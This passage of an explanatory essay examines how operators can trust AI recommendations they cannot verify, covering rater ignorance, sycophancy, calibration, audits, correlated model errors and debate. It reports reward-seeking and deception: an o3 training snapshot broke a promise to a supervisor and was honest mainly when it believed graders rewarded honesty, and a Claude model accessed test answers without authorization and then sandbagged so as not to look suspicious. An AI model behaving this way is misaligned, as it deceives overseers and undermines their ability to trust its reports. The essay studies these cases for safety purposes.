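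Raters could remove this incentive by being more suspicious. The AI no longer gains by hiding errors once raters believe that a silent log conceals a failure more than five times out of six. But suspicion can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10 per cent of the time, so the AI should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point. Raters who are 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure will value this decision at −4.4. If the AI instead tries to install CUDA and shows any errors, the average result is −2.5, and raters value it correctly. Training will therefore favor an installation that will probably fail, because it shows raters that the AI is hiding nothing.

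Something similar could happen if the plant trained its AI on ratings from operators who never see inside the pipe. If the operators take silence to mean that the pipe is sound, the AI could earn better ratings by leaving out an ambiguous reading. If they take silence to mean that something is wrong, it could earn better ratings by recommending that engineers shut the valve and open the casing, which would lose the plant a day's production just to show that the pipe is sound. Operators can't avoid both problems by adopting a general level of suspicion, because the right interpretation of silence depends on when the AI stays silent. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between ratings and true values would disappear if the raters knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. The warehouse operator needs similar knowledge about the robot before its request can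 help her.

A developer can try to correct for the raters' ignorance by modeling what they believe when they see each log. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best action, while training with this correction found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The developer must know the raters' beliefs to use this method, and even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough. The log of a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the developer cannot learn from ratings of such logs whether people object to the suppression when nothing goes wrong.

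The theory also makes the simplifying assumption that raters imagine every course of events consistent with the log and average how good each would be, which nobody does with a log of thousands of lines. Lang and colleagues expect real problems to be at least as bad as the ones in their model. They suggest combining a few ratings from people who see everything, which are harder to collect, with many from people who don't, or letting raters question the AI about what it did. Questioning helps only if the AI answers truthfully, so developers would need a way to train it to answer truthfully about things the raters cannot see.

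### Models that side with the grader

Developers also train language models with automated *graders*, programs that score the model's output. A model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both kinds of model behave the same way, so we can't tell from their behavior which kind we have.

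*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model favors its grader's preferences over its user's by changing what it believes those preferences are. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented research papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents say that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in computer code, while users prefer the ordinary way. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then compare how often each copy uses the compact style when writing code. If the copy trained to believe that graders prefer the compact style uses it 80 per cent of the time and the other copy uses it 30 per cent of the time, the gap in the grader's favor is 50 percentage points. Since both sets of documents discuss both styles, a large gap suggests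 that the model gives more weight to the grader's preference than to the user's.

The researchers applied this test to snapshots from a training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The snapshots often sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, and this tendency grew as training went on. When the documents set users, the leadership and a fictional European law against one another, the gaps between them stayed small. Training had made the model more responsive to graders, not to authority in general.

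The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its work without that tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on these experiments, reports how often it broke the promise:

| | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
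|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned anything about the grader's preferences, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. Its behavior changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent might conclude that the model had become trustworthy, although its honesty depended on what it thought would earn a reward. The early snapshot is harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made it break its promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient to it.

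To check that the method measures what they intended, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for that model and 33 for the original version. On short programming tasks, the method also correctly identified which authority the researchers had trained a model to please, whether users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

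These percentages do not describe any model in public use, since the snapshots had no safety training and researchers had given them false beliefs. But there are signs of similar behavior elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers on a test and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as downplaying issues.

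The problem in the software example arose because the raters could not see enough to rate correctly. But a model that seeks rewards can cause trouble even if every rating in its training was right. It may report every bad reading during training because a grader checks its reports against the sensor log, then have no particular reason to do so at the sealed pipe, where nobody can check. The experiments varied what the model believed the grader wanted, but not whether it believed anyone could check its reports, so they did not test this situation directly.

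### Advice that leans toward the user's view

An AI can also leave out facts because the user would rather not hear them. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to flatter users and support what they already think. A sycophantic AI might tell a user who hopes to keep production running more about why the valve can stay open than about why it should shut.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how sycophancy affects people's choices. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first reported which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some chatted with an ordinary AI model, and others chatted with one whose instructions made it more sycophantic.

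The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. The choices of participants with opposite leanings moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82 per cent of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected such advice to drive them further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, participants who had talked to the ordinary model were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than those without AI. The more sycophantic model brought people together less, but it did not drive them measurably further apart than having no AI.

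Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence by saying that people extract the information from the advice and allow for its slant. If you know that a friend praises everything you cook, you can infer from a lukewarm compliment that the soup is bad. Participants who used AI less often converged less, perhaps because they did not know how much to discount the advice. The model also mentioned opposing arguments, though less often, and choices converged more when it mentioned a larger share of them.

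The result is encouraging for people who can judge the arguments they hear. The participants had a full description of each task, and the AI had no private evidence about it. A user who lacks the evidence can allow for an AI's slant on average, but she still won't know the missing fact in a particular case.

In the warehouse example, suppose the robot never gives a false warning and reports a failing shelf 90 per cent of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance that the shelf is failing drops from 30 to about 4 per cent. Now suppose a second robot tends to withhold bad news and reports only 30 per cent of failing shelves. An operator who knows this will correctly put the chance of a failing shelf at 23 per cent when the robot reports nothing. That is below her threshold of 34 per cent, so she lets the grasp go ahead. In 1,000 grasps, 300 would involve a failing shelf. The first robot would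 fail to report 30 of them, and the second 210. Her estimate is accurate in both cases, but she has many more accidents with the second robot.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, including what the models should disclose. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. The warehouse robot is in such a situation if its instructions are to fetch items and do not mention brackets.

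The revised Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, asks the model to consider how the user might respond to "relevant information" and "overlooked consequences". The model can raise such points "when appropriate", but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people who are about to make a mistake and then letting them make it. In the sealed pipe case, the AI would mention the ambiguous reading and leave the decision about the valve to the operator.

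The words "when appropriate" leave the model much discretion. An AI that monitors several hundred sensors cannot mention every reading, and the operator cannot tell whether the readings it omitted were trivial or important. The warehouse example suggests a more specific test, which is whether the fact would change what the user does. The bracket passes this test because knowing about it would lead the operator to stop the grasp instead of approving it. However, the robot needs some idea of what she values to apply the test, and it does not know this.

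Under the Spec, as summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should also describe its knowledge and actions truthfully and admit when it is unsure. Such statements help the operator only if the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. The AI may also be certain of something the operator cannot check. If it is certain that pressure has dropped, for example, it could still tell him that he can look up whether such a drop is dangerous but cannot confirm that it happened. He would then know which part of the argument he was taking on trust.

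For AI systems that act on their own, the relevant guidance is about side effects. A coding agent that deletes old files while fixing a bug may leave no sign of this in the result the user sees. In the previous Spec, the principle on controlling and communicating side effects was among the rules that only OpenAI can set. Mowshowitz reports that the revision lets users explicitly override it, and regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference. A user who tells an agent not to bother her with details might not realize she is giving up her only source of information about them. Under the revised Spec, models should also make their actions legible to the people who oversee them and flag any evidence that this oversight has failed.

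Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document. Rules help a user who cannot check a recommendation because she can learn them in advance. If the robot's rule is to report every damaged bracket, she can take its silence to mean that it found none. A model that relies on character might report a hazard that no rule covers, but its silence would be harder for her to interpret.

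Neither kind of document helps the user unless the model follows it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" toward which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems, and they present tests of how well models follow it. Such tests can mislead, because a model may behave differently depending on what it thinks is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues' late snapshot was honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A more informative test would use a known fault that the model has no reason to think anyone else can find. For example, the plant's engineers could put a cracked pipe inside a sealed casing, give the AI its usual sensors and check whether it reports the crack.

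## Can a track record stand in for checking each recommendation?

Planting one cracked pipe shows engineers how the AI handles that one crack. They can build a track record by comparing many of its recommendations with what is actually inside the casings. An operator who can't judge a particular recommendation can then use the record to judge the AI. Patients depend on medical laboratories in the same way. They can't check a blood result themselves, but an inspector can test the laboratory by sending it samples whose contents are known.

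### How many checks a record needs

Suppose the engineers pick *n* past recommendations at random, open those casings and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *e*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the engineers can rule out any error rate that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about

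*e* = 3/*n*.

Thirty cases without an error therefore support only the claim that the AI errs less than 10 per cent of the time, while 300 support a claim of less than 1 per cent. If the engineers find one error in 300 cases, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6 per cent.

The record the operator needs depends on the stakes. Suppose again that the plant's managers consider an injury 20 times as bad as a lost day of production, and that the AI recommends leaving the valve open. He should accept the recommendation only if the chance that it is wrong is below 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. Sixty-two clean checks would support that, provided they all covered recommendations to leave a valve open. An overall record can hide missed failures. If 99 pipes in 100 are sound, an AI that recommends leaving every valve open will be right 99 per cent of the time without ever detecting a failing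 pipe.

Random checks can also miss a weak spot. Suppose the AI always fails with newly repaired pipes in freezing weather, and these make up 2 per cent of cases. Each random check has a 98 per cent chance of picking some other kind of case, so 100 checks miss the weak spot with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The engineers would then report no errors, even though the AI is wrong every time in these conditions. They would need about 150 checks to reduce the risk of missing the weak spot to 5 per cent, and about 3,000 if it covered one case in a thousand. But if they suspected repaired pipes, a single check of a newly repaired pipe in freezing weather would reveal the failure.

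The calculation holds only if future cases resemble the ones the engineers checked and the AI has not changed. A new version may have weak spots that the old one lacked. The AI must also behave the same way whether or not it expects to be checked, which a reward-seeking model like the late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 might not do.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

An audit needs the correct answers, which can take a lot of work to establish. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had at least four physicians independently review the record of each of 121 hospital patients to determine why the patient had acute respiratory failure, then averaged the physicians' ratings. If most of the physicians make the same mistake about a patient, this method counts the mistake as the correct answer.

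The AI's mistakes may also come to light too late. If a weakened pipe takes six months to burst and the developer updates the AI every three months, the engineers will never have a complete record of the version in use. If they count every pipe that has not burst yet as a success, each new version will look better than it is.

Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. When an operator shuts a valve, the pipe doesn't burst, whether or not it was failing. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

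A track record that counts only the recommendations an operator followed can make an AI look more accurate than it is. Suppose an AI recommends leaving 100 valves open and is wrong about 10 of them. An operator with a good gauge overrides 20 of the recommendations, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Of the 80 valves left open, 2 should have been closed, so the AI appears to be right 97.5 per cent of the time instead of 90. A manager who relied on this record might decide that the operator was unnecessary, and the number of valves wrongly left open would rise from 2 to 10. The operator at the sealed pipe distorts the record less, because he has no evidence and any overrides he makes are unrelated to the AI's mistakes. In either case, the engineers can avoid the problem by opening a random sample of casings regardless of what the operator decided.

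### What people do with a known error rate

Even a perfect record gives the operator only an average, and people often use averages badly. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on how people respond to alarms in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. In the first, 56 students responded to alarms about faulty containers while doing mental arithmetic as a second task. They could not see any data behind the alarms, but they knew how reliable the alarms were because they had completed 100 practice trials with feedback and then seen the exact figures.

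Between 10 and 90 per cent of the alarms were true, depending on the group (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent), because faults were more common in some groups than in others. The alarm system was equally good in every group, catching 80 per cent of faulty containers and giving false alarms for 40 per cent of good ones. When about 5 per cent of containers are faulty, only one in ten alarms is true, but when 82 per cent are faulty, nine in ten are. A record from one plant can therefore be badly wrong for another plant that uses the same system.

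Manzey and colleagues explain that people who know only an alarm's reliability will be right most often if they respond to every alarm when most are true and to none when most are false. In the three groups where no more than half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored nearly all of them, 3 responded to nearly all, and 16 responded to some and ignored others. Mixing responses lowers accuracy for the same reason that random overriding does in the override formula. If 30 per cent of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 30 per cent of them will be right 58 per cent of the time, while someone who ignores them all will be right 70 per cent of the time. However, a person who ignores every alarm will miss every fault the system detects, which would be unacceptable if the alarms were about injuries.

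In the second experiment, another 80 students could look up accurate data behind each alarm, which took them away from the second task for about eight seconds. They ignored very few alarms. When only 10 per cent of alarms were true, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98 per cent of the time. When 70 per cent were true, they were right only 82 per cent of the time, because they more often responded without checking. Because checking took time, students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 items of the second task, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

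Recent research has found mixed effects from telling people how accurate an AI is. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged a quarter of the 192 pairs without AI. For the rest, they saw an AI's answer and were told its accuracy was 95 per cent, 70 per cent or unknown. These figures were made up, since the same AI gave all the answers and was right about 93 per cent of the time.

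Telling people how accurate the AI was did not improve their performance. They did about equally well under all three labels, and their average was highest when the accuracy was unknown. They did better with the AI than without it, but on average they did not beat the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than people working without it. Only 14 pairs came with wrong answers, too few to detect small differences between the labels.

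The 95 per cent label was close to the truth, and a participant who believed it could have matched the AI's accuracy by accepting all its answers. But participants could see the faces, and they rejected some correct answers under every label. The 70 per cent label was used to test whether understating the AI's accuracy would make people rely on it less. Responses differed in that direction, but the differences were not statistically significant.

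*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result with true figures. Its 272 participants judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from a simple prediction model that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants were told this figure, while others saw the model's confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar people. Each kind of information improved decisions over having none. Participants were better at telling when to trust the model if they saw its confidence or its accuracy for similar people. The operator needs this kind of information because it varies from case to case. The participants had ten practice rounds and found out after every decision whether they had been right, which may have taught them how to use the figures.

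### Confidence in each recommendation

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey explain that operators endanger safety if they ignore ordinary alarms but lose productivity if they check every one. They therefore studied alarms that indicate how likely a fault is, which could let operators concentrate on the doubtful cases. An AI can do something similar by stating its confidence.

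Its confidence should be well calibrated, but calibration isn't enough. Suppose three AIs each recommend leaving 100 valves open, and each is right 90 times:

| | Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI A | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| AI B | 99% | 80 | 79 |
| | 55% | 20 | 11 |
| AI C | 99% | 100 | 90 |

A and B are both well calibrated, but A's confidence never varies, so it can't help the operator tell one case from another. If an injury is as bad as 20 lost days, a 10 per cent risk is too high, and he should shut the valve every time. The plant would then lose 90 days of production unnecessarily. With B, he can leave the valve open when its confidence is 99 per cent and shut it when its confidence is 55 per cent. This leads to one injury and 11 unnecessary shutdowns, equivalent to 31 lost days. C is overconfident. If he believes it, he leaves the valve open every time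 and there are ten injuries, equivalent to 200 lost days.

He can't tell B from C by looking at a single recommendation marked "99 per cent". The engineers must also audit the stated confidence, which takes many cases. To show that an AI errs less than 1 per cent of the time when it states 99 per cent confidence, they need to check 300 recommendations at that confidence level alone and find no errors.

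Language models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88 per cent confident and 79 per cent correct. They tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

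In one set of questions, models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and say how confident they were that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers used US government life tables to calculate the true probability that a guess was that close. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8 per cent of the time.

| Model | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
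|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 (2024) | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 49.8% | 54.0% |

All five models guessed about equally well, but the two newer ones, which reason at length before answering, were much better at estimating how often they would be right. These averages hide large errors on the hardest questions. When the guess had to be within one year, the 11 models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the true probability was only 9.6 per cent.

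ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 questions with four possible answers. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at random and always reports 25 per cent confidence can expect 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, including one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

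The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score could mean only that a model answers many questions correctly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 per cent of the time, and if it had always reported that figure as its confidence, it would have scored 0.143, which is worse than its actual score. Its confidence therefore helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Separating them may have been easier than it would be at the plant, because a quarter of the questions were about things the models had no information on, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can get a good score partly by recognizing such questions.

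When every question is of the same kind, confidence can be much less useful. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a confidence figure mostly reflected which model had produced it. The paper cites research attributing overconfidence to training with rewards, which can teach a model to exploit the reward instead of reporting its uncertainty. Small models may be worse still. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report almost complete confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

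The information may still exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in models' internal activity, but this estimate was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This requires access to the model's internals, so the operator would depend on the developer.

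Users also need to know how to interpret the figures. In another face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people the AI's answer either alone or with a score for how similar it found the two faces. The scores made people more certain and raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but did not help when the AI was wrong. The AI's errors mostly had scores close to the cut-off between a match and a mismatch, which could have warned users. But a user who doesn't know that the cut-off is 60 per cent has no reason to find a score of 58 per cent suspicious.

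### When the AI stays silent

An AI can withhold its doubtful recommendations instead of stating low confidence in them, which is called *selective prediction*. Designers of such systems often assume that when the AI withholds a recommendation, people decide as they would have without an AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed and treated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of these or none.

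The mechanism for withholding predictions was idealized. Knowing the right answers, the researchers picked out 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, on which it was right only 10 per cent of the time. Some clinicians saw these predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you". Every clinician also judged some patients without AI. For these 28 predictions, the results were as follows:

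| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments they had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39 to 46 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

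Clinicians may have taken the AI's silence to mean that the patient did not have the disease. They had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this, but the rule may have been harder to remember while they were working on a case. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may also have missed treatments because the diagnoses the AI showed came to mind more easily than the ones it withheld. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments with AI than without it, compared with 13 points more for the others. Experience with these tools may therefore help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

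Selective prediction still appears to have been better overall than showing every prediction. On the other 107 predictions, where the AI was right 91 per cent of the time, clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76 per cent without AI to 81 per cent when they saw all its predictions and 83 per cent when it withheld the bad ones. Weighting the two sets by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73 per cent without AI, 75 per cent with every prediction shown and 77 per cent with selective prediction. A real system would probably do less well because it would have to identify which of its predictions were likely to be wrong.

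The clinicians could also rely on the patient's history, X-ray and test results. If the AI at the sealed pipe gives no recommendation, the operator learns only that the case is doubtful. The managers would have to tell him in advance what to do then, for example to shut the valve.

### Choosing among systems of unknown quality

A user who can't judge recommendations may still be able to choose whose recommendations to follow. Economists have studied markets in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"). These buyers will pay only for average quality, so sellers of good products, which cost more to make, may leave the market. Their departure lowers average quality, which lowers the price further.

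Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment on choosing among ten AI systems, with prices held fixed to study the buyers. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group.

Some participants saw only each system's accuracy in earlier tests. This was a partial disclosure, because a third of the bad systems had high test accuracy but had learned from poor data and failed in actual use. By avoiding every system with low test accuracy and choosing at random among the rest, a participant could expect the following:

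| Bad systems out of ten | Right if choosing among all ten | Right if avoiding low test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. With six bad systems, delegating is therefore worthwhile only if people know the test results. With nine, people should decide for themselves even if they know them.

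When three systems were bad, participants who saw the test results made about 1.2 more right decisions out of ten than those who saw nothing. When six were bad, they made about 0.8 more. They delegated about as often as the others but chose better systems when they did. When nine were bad, there was no clear gain, and they still chose bad systems much too often.

Participants without any information had 30 rounds to learn how common bad systems were, but their estimates hardly improved. They found out whether a system was right only when they delegated to it, and a new set of systems replaced the old one after every decision, so no system could build up a track record. Test results can make up for this lack of experience only if the tests resemble actual use. A plant manager choosing an AI for sealed pipes would need results from tests on pipes like the plant's own, on cases the developer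 had not selected.

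## Can a second AI or a formal proof do the checking?

The plant can learn from test results how often an AI is right about pipes like the sealed one, but not whether it is right about this pipe today. That requires something other than the operator to examine the evidence. The plant could give the readings to a second AI and see whether it agrees, or have two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of the operator. For some claims, the plant could ask for a proof that a computer can check. The operator doesn't need to see the readings in any of these arrangements.

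### What agreement between two models is worth

Suppose an operator asks two models whether to shut a valve, and each is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. If their errors are independent, they agree in 82 cases (81 right and 1 wrong), so an answer they agree on is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time. In the other 18 cases they disagree, so the operator knows that one of them is wrong.

Suppose that half of each model's errors come from a drifted sensor that both models read, and that their remaining errors never coincide. Out of 100 cases, both are then wrong in 5 and agree in 90, so an answer they agree on is wrong 5.6 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, the plant's managers would accept a risk of at most 4.8 per cent. If agreed recommendations to leave a valve open are wrong at these rates, the operator should follow them when the errors are independent but not when the models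 share a sensor. In both situations, he sees only that the models agree. Adding more models that use the same sensor wouldn't help, because all of them would still be wrong together in those 5 cases.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

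p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A correlation of 0 means that the errors coincide only by chance. When both error rates are 10 per cent, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, and the shared sensor corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

The formula also shows why a less similar second model may be no better as a check. Suppose two models each err 10 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, so both are wrong in 4.2 per cent of cases. The plant replaces one with another developer's model, which lowers the correlation to 0.26 but errs 15 per cent of the time. Both are now wrong in 4.3 per cent of cases.

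Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when 15 models with public weights judged whether claims were true. They used probes, simple programs that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a buyer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

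The same researchers describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator could ask each model separately whether the pipe is safe and whether it is unsafe. If both models say yes to both questions, he can tell without any readings that they have accepted the same false claim. In the experiments, the method caught 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't catch models that are consistently wrong, as they probably would be if a sensor had drifted.

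### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that a plant that upgrades both its models may get fewer errors, but the checking model may miss a larger share of those that remain.

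Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

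The models made some of these shared errors because they all lacked the same evidence. Several of the hardest questions were about a government resolution that the researchers had not included, or a court ruling too recent to be in the training data. Asking more models could not provide the missing document, just as a second AI can't provide a reading that the plant never took.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a pool is wrong about the same question. The pool contained up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

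| Task | Models | Average correlation of errors | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 67 | 0.53 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0.25 | 0 of 130 |

If dozens of models choose from only a few options, at least one will often pick the right answer by luck. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions without the options, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Programming and multiple-choice science have almost the same average correlation in the table but very different rates of joint failure. Chen proves that for three or more models, correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all of them fail together, so a buyer has to measure that directly.

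When all the models are wrong, it is less dangerous if their answers differ, because the disagreement is a warning. In Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*, a panel of models from different developers never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 60 problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They all gave the same wrong answer on 3 per cent of graduate-level science questions and on 14.3 per cent of questions in a general knowledge test with up to ten options. The mathematics result is compatible with Chen's, since models can all fail to solve a problem and still arrive at different numbers.

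In a simplified version of Liu's model, the chance that *M* models all agree on a wrong answer is the chance that all are wrong multiplied by *s*ᴹ, where *s* is the probability that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. With four models and an *s* of 0.3, the models agree in fewer than one in a hundred of the cases where all are wrong. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *s* is 1 and the models agree whenever all are wrong. The plant might therefore learn more by asking two AIs how many hours the pipe will last than by asking whether to shut the valve, because if they make different mistakes in the calculation, their figures will probably differ.

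Adding models brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is roughly

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which gives 2.2 votes for nine models with the measured average correlation of 0.39. However many models Kohli added at this correlation, they would never be worth more than 2.6 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, although independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. This may overstate the problem, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed about the sentences. Some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings.

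Asking each model the same question several times may not reveal the shared errors either. In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when models shared a wrong answer, they usually repeated it across attempts. All four models were wrong on 6 of the 46 questions.

A person may be a better second opinion than another AI, even if the person is less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the plant's AI errs 10 per cent of the time, it and a second AI with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.77 would both be wrong in 7.9 per cent of cases. The plant's AI and an engineer who errs 20 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, would both be wrong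 in only 4.4 per cent. However, the engineer would disagree with the plant's AI in about 21 of every 100 cases, compared with 4 for the second AI. Those disagreements would have to be resolved, and the engineer would need time to read the sensor log.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

When two models agree, the operator hears no argument against their answer. Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable AIs must defend opposite answers, responding to each other over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

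Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The experimenters assign it the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others, and the judge can ask it questions. If judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent is probably the reason, since both groups heard from a capable AI. In the sealed pipe example, an AI arguing for leaving the valve open could fail to mention an ambiguous reading, but its opponent would have a reason to bring it up.

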